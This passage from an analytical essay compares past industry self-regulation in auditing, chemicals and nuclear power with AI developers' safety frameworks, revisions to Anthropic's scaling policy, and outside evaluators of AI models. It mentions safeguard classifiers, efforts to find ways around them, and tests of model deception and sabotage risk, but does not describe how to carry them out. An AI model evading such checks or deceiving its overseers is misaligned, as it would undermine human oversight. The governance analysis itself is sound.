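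There is a sensible argument for concentrating on a firm's controls, since a fault in them can spoil hundreds of audits and an inspector can read only a few. But peer reviewers also concentrated on controls, and Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified report on that basis weeks after Enron corrected its accounts. PCAOB inspectors have no fee to lose and can open any file, but that advantage shrinks as they open fewer files.

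## The conditions under which self-regulation fails

American auditing before 2002 met all six conditions that its critics had raised in the 1970s. For each condition, the table gives a test that an outsider could apply to any industry and a piece of evidence from accounting.

| Condition | Test | Evidence from accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Firms control the overseer | Can the firms cut its budget or narrow its job? | In May 2000 the SEC Practice Section stopped a review by refusing to pay for it |
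| Inspectors depend on the inspected | Does a firm choose or pay its inspector, or inspect it in turn? | 914 of 1,001 firms hired their own peer reviewer |
| Firms control the rules | Can the firms rewrite a rule, or keep it vague, when it starts to cost them money? | The profession's Accounting Principles Board often approved rival methods in a single standard |
| Sanctions are weak | Can the overseer make a large firm lose more than it gained from misconduct? | The harshest penalty was expulsion from a professional body |
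| Leniency pays | Does the person deciding expect to gain more from leniency than to lose from exposure? | Some firms' pay schemes punished auditors whose toughness put consulting sales at risk |
| Failures stay hidden | Can outsiders learn of a failure before it does great harm? | Peer reviewers skipped audits that were the subject of lawsuits |

The Accounting Principles Board (APB) was set up in 1959, and only AICPA members could sit on it. A PCAOB board member who traced this history said the APB approved so many alternative accounting treatments because it could not resist pressure from the clients of its members' firms.

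The conditions overlap. In the earlier formula, an auditor gives in when the profit from keeping a client, *V*, exceeds *p* × *L*, the chance of exposure times the loss from it. Weak sanctions lower *L* and hidden failures lower *p*, so both make an auditor more likely to give in. Firms that control the overseer, the inspectors and the rules can keep both *p* and *L* low, which has the same effect less directly.

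Accounting met all six conditions, so it can't show which of them caused self-regulation to fail. Industries that met only some of them are more informative, and the two best-known cases are chemicals and nuclear power.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry was already falling, and between 1980 and 1990 the share who viewed it favourably dropped from 30 to 14 percent. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appear only in industries that the public and government distrust or think unsafe.

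The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices but set no specific targets for results. For example, one code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

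These details come from King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), who tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They then scored each company by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that estimate. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996.

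Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of cutting emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2.

The evidence that members lagged is weaker than the evidence that the programme did not help. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, members' slower progress relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant. However, this test had little data to draw on because few companies joined or left the programme. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier.

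Companies also choose whether to join, and those that expect trouble cutting pollution may be more likely to do so, which would bias comparisons between members and non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using pressures on a company's other plants. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, making its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, equal to about four years of reductions at the average plant's rate of 4 percent a year.

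King and Lenox suggest that the anti-pollution programme increased pollution because membership acted as a "smoke screen" that made clean and dirty companies look alike and took pressure off the dirty ones. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) describes a related theoretical danger, that a self-regulator's investigations displace the penalties customers would otherwise impose through reputation. Andersen's clean peer review may have similarly reassured clients.

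### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

Responsible Care also covered plant safety, where it seems to have worked. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent.

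The size of this effect is doubtful. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12, so the estimate implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate elsewhere. The result was only weakly significant, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, they found a smaller and more plausible fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

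Even with the smaller figure, the comparison is useful because the same association ran both halves of the programme, with the same self-assessments and no penalties. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by what companies stood to gain. Fewer accidents lowered insurance and liability costs, and managers could prevent many accidents through closer attention. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a company might get nothing back.

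A chemical company that neglected safety faced substantial costs from lawsuits and insurers, whatever its trade association did, but one that neglected pollution control often did not.

### Adding independent inspectors

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. The change replaced self-assessment with outside inspection, so it can serve as a test of the second condition, but only a rough one, because the association also made other large changes to the programme, including a new system for managing environmental and safety performance.

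*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, not how much it emitted. Accounting's peer reviewers also judged firms' systems rather than their results.

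Certification may work better in environmental management. An earlier draft of the study (2013) describes research on ISO 14001, an international standard that also requires outside audits. Two of the more careful studies it describes found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified plants did.

The American Chemistry Council still relies on these audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

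### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants and presses them to fix the problems it finds. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The utilities pay for INPO and run it, so it fails the test of independence at least as badly as the Public Oversight Board did. But INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO couldn't close a reactor itself, but according to King and Lenox, it had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

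The title of Rees's book refers to the utilities' shared risk. An accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them, so each utility had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Utilities also insure one another through a mutual company that considers INPO's evaluations when setting premiums, so a bad rating has an immediate financial cost.

Shared exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the chemical companies had it too. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so all of the companies suffered after Bhopal. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that when the whole industry suffers from one company's failure, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Shared exposure gives companies a reason to want a strict programme, but each would prefer it to be strict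 only for its rivals.

The utilities had two other advantages. There were fewer of them, so a laggard was easier to spot and harder to ignore. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less. There were also few large audit firms, but they competed for clients who could leave a strict firm for a lenient one.

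The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution. Nearly every American reactor belonged to INPO, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Some of the improvement may be due to the NRC alone.

### A model of lax enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how strict a self-regulator would choose to be. In the model, a client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. The client can't see the investment's result, so the agent can falsely report a poor one and keep the difference. The client can discourage this by paying a fee for reported success, and the self-regulator can do so by investigating agents and punishing those who lie. Agents compete with one another for clients, but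 the self-regulator they belong to sets the chance of investigation to maximise their combined welfare.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) gives a numerical example of the model. An investment pays 200 one time in four and otherwise pays 20. When it pays 200, the broker can report 20 and pocket 180, but he keeps nothing if someone investigates. With no investigations, the client has to offer him 180 to make honesty worthwhile. With a 32 percent chance of investigation, lying is risky enough that a cautious broker will report honestly for 83.

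The table shows three levels of enforcement without government involvement. The payoffs are Van Koten and Ortmann's, and the other figures follow from their assumptions. Clients have alternatives worth between 5 and 105, so some stay away when fees are high.

| Chance of investigation | Fee for a reported success | Clients who hire a broker | Brokers' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
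| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

The self-regulator picks 32 percent, where its members earn the most, although clients would have preferred 67 percent. It avoids zero only because the fees at that level would drive away too many clients.

Suppose the government can add investigations of its own, at four times the cost. It sees the self-regulator's investigation rate and then does whatever is best for clients. If the self-regulator picks 32 percent, the government adds another 32 percent, and the brokers' payoff falls from 17 to 10. If the self-regulator picks 67 percent, the government has no reason to act and the brokers get 11. So the self-regulator picks 67 percent, which is just enough to keep the government out.

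The difference between 11 and 10 is small, so the threat has to be very credible. If the government responds to lax enforcement with probability *q*, the brokers can expect 17 − 7*q* from being lax. This is less than 11 only if *q* is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. The threshold depends on the assumed payoffs, so it isn't an estimate for any real industry, but it shows how a threat that firms half believe could leave their behaviour unchanged.

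Van Koten and Ortmann also had 168 people play versions of this game for money in Prague. By the last few rounds, pairs reached the predicted outcome 50 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected from random choices. Most of the mistakes came from players in the self-regulator's role, who had to anticipate the government's reply. The experiment suggests that people can learn to respond to such a threat when they see all the payoffs and the "government" earns money by reacting at once, but a real legislature reacts more slowly and has other issues to deal with.

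Two of the model's assumptions fit accounting badly. The model assumes that the government knows exactly how strict the self-regulator is, but Congress relied on assurances from the SEC and the Public Oversight Board. It also assumes that clients can ensure honesty by paying a higher fee, so nobody cheats and the only harm is that clients pay too much. Investors could not do this, because the audited company paid the auditor. Lax enforcement in auditing could therefore do more harm than the model predicts.

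### When the threat fades

The accounting profession behaved much as the model would predict. It created peer review and the Public Oversight Board in 1977, when Congress was considering taking over its regulation. In May 2000, when no bill to do so was close to passing, it cut off funding for a review that the SEC had requested. The PCAOB board member thought one aim of many reforms since the 1930s was to stave off independent oversight "if only a little bit longer". Scandals could produce the same pattern without any calculation by the profession, because they embarrass it and alarm Congress at the same time, but they don't explain why the firms resisted the 2000 review.

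The threat of a new law may also matter less than ordinary inspections. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

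This complicates the model, in which the threat makes firms behave. A firm that promises to reform under threat may do only enough to end the threat. Regular inspections make it harder to stop there. The accountants had promised to reform under threat, and for 25 years no government inspector routinely checked their audits.

### The case for self-regulation

In Van Koten and Ortmann's figures, clients do best when the self-regulator investigates under threat. They get 13, compared with 6 when the government does all the investigating at the same rate, and brokers get 11 instead of 8. Both do better because an investigation costs the government 40 but the self-regulator only 10, and clients end up paying the difference. Most of this advantage would disappear if the government could investigate as cheaply.

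The assumption that insiders can investigate more cheaply is reasonable, because they know where to look. Local peer reviewers did, and they were harsher than PCAOB inspectors. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended self-regulation for oil and gas drillers. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that the commission thought companies had better information, technology and resources for managing risk than regulators did.

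Self-regulation can also introduce requirements before the law does. According to the earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13 percent of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. So companies that took the codes seriously were doing many of these things years before the law required them to. The codes may even have given legislators something to copy. But some companies adopted the codes without changing much, as the pollution results show.

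### Which conditions matter most

The table applies the six conditions to the programmes described above. Some of the entries are judgements, especially for INPO.

| Condition | Auditing before 2002 | Responsible Care on pollution | Responsible Care on accidents | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms control the overseer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors depend on the inspected | Yes | Yes, until 2005 | Yes, until 2005 | Partly |
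| Firms control the rules | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Sanctions are weak | Yes | Yes | Partly, because of lawsuits | No, because of the NRC |
| Leniency pays | Yes | Yes | Less | Less |
| Failures stay hidden | Yes | Partly | No | From the public, but not always from the NRC |
| Outcome | Failed | Failed | Probably helped | Probably worked |

The comparison most strongly supports weak sanctions and profitable leniency as conditions for failure, because they best separate the failures from the successes. The two halves of Responsible Care differ in little else. An industry body with no real power of its own may still work if someone else can punish its members. INPO could rely on the NRC, and chemical companies faced lawsuits and insurers.

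The evidence is mixed on whether hiding failures makes self-regulation fail. Chemical companies' emissions were public, yet members of the industry's program did not improve faster than non-members, although King and Lenox had to do a great deal of work to turn the raw reports into a fair comparison. INPO keeps its plant evaluations from the public and still seems to have worked. Whether someone with the power to act learns of failures probably matters more than whether everyone can see them.

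Independent inspection has a weaker record than one might expect. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists clear and impartial evaluation as a necessary feature of effective programmes, second to pressure from government or campaign groups. He may be right, since accounting firms that chose their own reviewers tended to get more favourable reports. But certification did not reduce chemical companies' emissions. Independent inspection may be necessary but not sufficient, especially if the inspector looks only at a company's procedures and nobody acts on the findings.

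How much it matters who controls the overseer and the rules is mostly a guess. INPO shows that an industry can run its own overseer without disaster when a strong regulator backs it. Control probably matters most without such a regulator, because firms can then weaken the overseer and nobody will stop them, as happened to the Public Oversight Board in 2000. None of these industries had an independent overseer with no state backing, which is the case that would test this idea.

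## AI safety frameworks and the companies' power to rewrite them

Before 2002, no audit firm could change an auditing standard alone, because it had to persuade a board that also included its rivals. An AI developer can change its safety framework without asking anyone outside the company, so it has more control over its rules than any accounting firm had. Developers use this power, as Anthropic has by issuing eight more versions of its framework since it published the first such framework in September 2023.

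### From threshold to release

The latest of these, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It begins with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons.

Staff test each new model to see whether it has reached a threshold. If it has, or they cannot rule that out, the company applies safeguards. For weapons-related thresholds, these include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. They also include security measures to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

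Every three to six months, experts inside Anthropic write a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. They need approval from both only if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

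The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves the changes after consulting the trust. The officer also interprets unclear passages and is one of the people staff can report violations to.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the "High" danger level, and during development too for one at the "Critical" level. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), staff write a case for why releasing a dangerous model would be safe, and an internal governance body judges the case.

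### The promise to pause

Anthropic promised the public in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop until they were.

The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how it broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards whenever another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and many people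 believed the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

The October 2024 revision also relaxed rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet. The company's public history of the policy lists four shortfalls from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the revision extended the deadline to six months. The old policy also required a safety margin, so that test results would still hold after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and the revision required only informal estimates.

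These lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. It lengthened the deadline because short ones led to rushed tests. But the deadline does little to constrain Anthropic if the company can double it after missing it.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put the standard into effect.

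### What replaced it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the first category. It moved tougher future requirements to the second, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

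The new version also replaced lists of required controls for future models with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for their models' safety. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness had made a similar complaint about the accountants' quality control standards.

Anthropic promised more disclosure in place of the pause. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will pursue and grade in public, though they are "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the efforts of all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The roadmap can therefore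 lead to real work, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the models it has released and some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company decided to proceed. The August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a section on what had changed in the policy since the previous report.

Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review.

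An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the pause:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a model past the automated research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall protection, and delay until it does |
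| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise applies when Anthropic is far ahead and the second when all of its rivals are careful. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, though it writes in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. A promise would matter most in such a race, and that may well be the actual situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

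### The argument over version 3.0

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, mainly that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests turned out to be too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

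Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and it might need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

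Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to the new policy but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

But they also thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A halt would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, while a report admitting high risk and justifying release anyway would not. They worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure. And if the problem was that no company could act alone, they thought Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

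Other critics were harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center counted more than 1,000 within a week. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had once counted AI safety advocates as its closest allies.

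The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. How many people signed is also no evidence of whether one company pausing alone would make the world safer. But they are right that Anthropic gave up a promise that had helped set it apart from its rivals.

### A threshold under revision

The threshold for automated AI research is probably the most important one, because AI that speeds up its own development could soon pass all the others. Its definition has changed several times:

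| Date | A model or company reaches the threshold when |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper level: it can dramatically accelerate AI development |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but progress means AI capabilities overall and not researchers' productivity |
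| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or the company sees or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI |

Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding test. If AI systems normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods, they would have to improve by a factor of about 81 in a year to meet it.

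On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. If a model reached that level, the company had to write a case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and showing how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, when this requirement seemed about to apply, version 3.0 removed it by abolishing the lower level. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public did not lose much information immediately.

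The July revision is harder to judge. Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach by specifying that it would not count as met if AI tools were merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later examined the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

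On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. In a document from the previous day, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest released model to have reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents.

Anthropic counted progress that it only expected, which a company determined to dodge its own rule would not have done. By November, though, declaring the threshold met had much lighter consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy. The company had to pursue its roadmap goals and accept outside review of its reports, but it did not have to stop. This fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives, since Anthropic made the declaration after removing the heaviest penalty for it.

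### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January. It did so to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). No particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

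Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The delay is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic would never give up time for safety after dropping its promise, but it does not show that the promise was unnecessary. Amodei chose when the delay began and what it was for, and in January the company will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping therefore depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the old policy tied it to thresholds and safeguards that others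 could read.

In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to Anthropic's old promise but would apply to every developer, which follows from the company's argument about acting alone. The accountants, by contrast, lobbied against the bill that ended their self-regulation.

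### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

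Each clause makes sense for a single company. If a dangerous model is already available, withholding another with slightly better safeguards may protect nobody. But if several developers reason this way, one careless release would let a second company lower its safeguards to just above the first's, and a third could then cite both. Each could truthfully argue that its own release added little danger, even if all the releases together added a lot.

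OpenAI's conditions would slow such a slide, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards would raise standards, but it covers only safeguards that Anthropic can adopt at similar or lower cost. Safeguards that are expensive to copy are also the ones companies are most likely to drop when a rival does.

### Did companies keep earlier pledges?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

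A score based on disclosure understates what secretive companies do, and companies have good reason to be secretive about security. The 11 companies that scored zero may have protected their models, but nobody outside could tell whether they had kept their word. For a voluntary promise, that is nearly as bad as breaking it, because reputation is the main thing enforcing it.

In a second set of pledges, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. By their count, at least four of the Seoul signatories still had none a year after the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time, and TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the company had missed its own deadline for the final version.

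The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Anthropic signed, and its February 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can technically keep the promise by raising them.

### Learning or retreat?

The case for letting companies change these rules is strong. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. Two and a half years later, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026, and a company that could never revise its framework would probably write a vaguer one.

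Accounting had rule changes that reflected real learning, such as the inventory checks that the profession adopted after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. Those checks responded to evidence of a danger and gave auditors more work. Anthropic's revisions are more mixed:

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: tests every six months, not three | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | Looser |
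| May 2025: no required protection from sophisticated insiders | The main danger does not come from theft by employees | Looser |
| February 2026: no general promise to pause | Less careful rivals would take the lead | Looser |
| April 2026: the trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewer | None in the changelog | Tighter |
| May 2026: new threshold for novel weapons | The old one did not track the danger well | Mixed: the model must be able to do more, but the weapon need not be as destructive |
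| July 2026: Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report | Its previous report already did so | Tighter |
| July 2026: fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company | Looser |

The reason for a change matters more than whether it tightens or loosens the rules. A company that finds a danger smaller than it feared should relax the rule, and the May 2025 and May 2026 changes at least rest on arguments about how harm would happen. The February 2026 change was a retreat. Anthropic explained it openly and may have been right, but it argued only that it could not accept the consequences of stopping development alone, not that its future models would be less dangerous than it had thought.

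A company is also more believable if it loosens a rule long before the rule could constrain it than if it waits until the last moment. Anthropic pointed out that it was restructuring its policy before reaching the highest levels, but it rewrote the automated research threshold when its models were already close to the old one.

Giving an outside body a say over changes could help distinguish revisions that reflect what a company has learned from those that back away from its commitments. To drop a rule, the PCAOB must publish a proposal, take comments and get the SEC's approval. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

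## Who checks AI developers, with what access and whose money

Anthropic can rewrite its safety framework without outside permission, but like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it lets outsiders test its models and review its reports. These external evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to the accountants' peer reviewers. The best known is METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's models in July 2026. Apollo Research tests, among other things, whether models deceive their users. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release.

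The terms vary a good deal, even for the same evaluator:

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | What it sees, and for how long | Who can edit or withhold the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic since October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | Much of what an employee sees, with no fixed end | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| METR, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | OpenAI | METR's donors | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
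| Apollo Research, testing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 | Anthropic | Usually the developer, at market rates | Two pre-release versions, for less than 12 days | Apollo redacts sensitive details; the contract is not public |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, by agreement | British taxpayers | A pre-release version, for three working days | Terms largely unpublished |
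| CAISI, testing Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, by agreement | American taxpayers | A pre-release version, for one week | Terms largely unpublished |
| Reviewers under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval | METR's donors, for the reviews so far | The unredacted Risk Report and some internal material | The reviewer publishes, subject to redactions |

In every row, the developer decided whether to give the evaluator access. Under these arrangements, a developer that falls out with METR can stop inviting it, whereas a public company that fell out with its auditor had to hire another because the law required an audit.

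### Donors, clients and free tokens

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists mostly foundations and individuals as its funders, and it also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that the developers normally charge for.

According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, many times the Public Oversight Board's last annual budget. The accountants stopped a Board review by refusing to pay for it. An AI developer could not stop a METR review that way, but it could still do so by withdrawing access, however much money METR has.

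Donations could push an evaluator towards severity, as fees push it towards leniency, because someone who gives to METR out of fear of AI might prefer alarming findings. METR's published verdicts show little sign of this, since it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from particular models was low.

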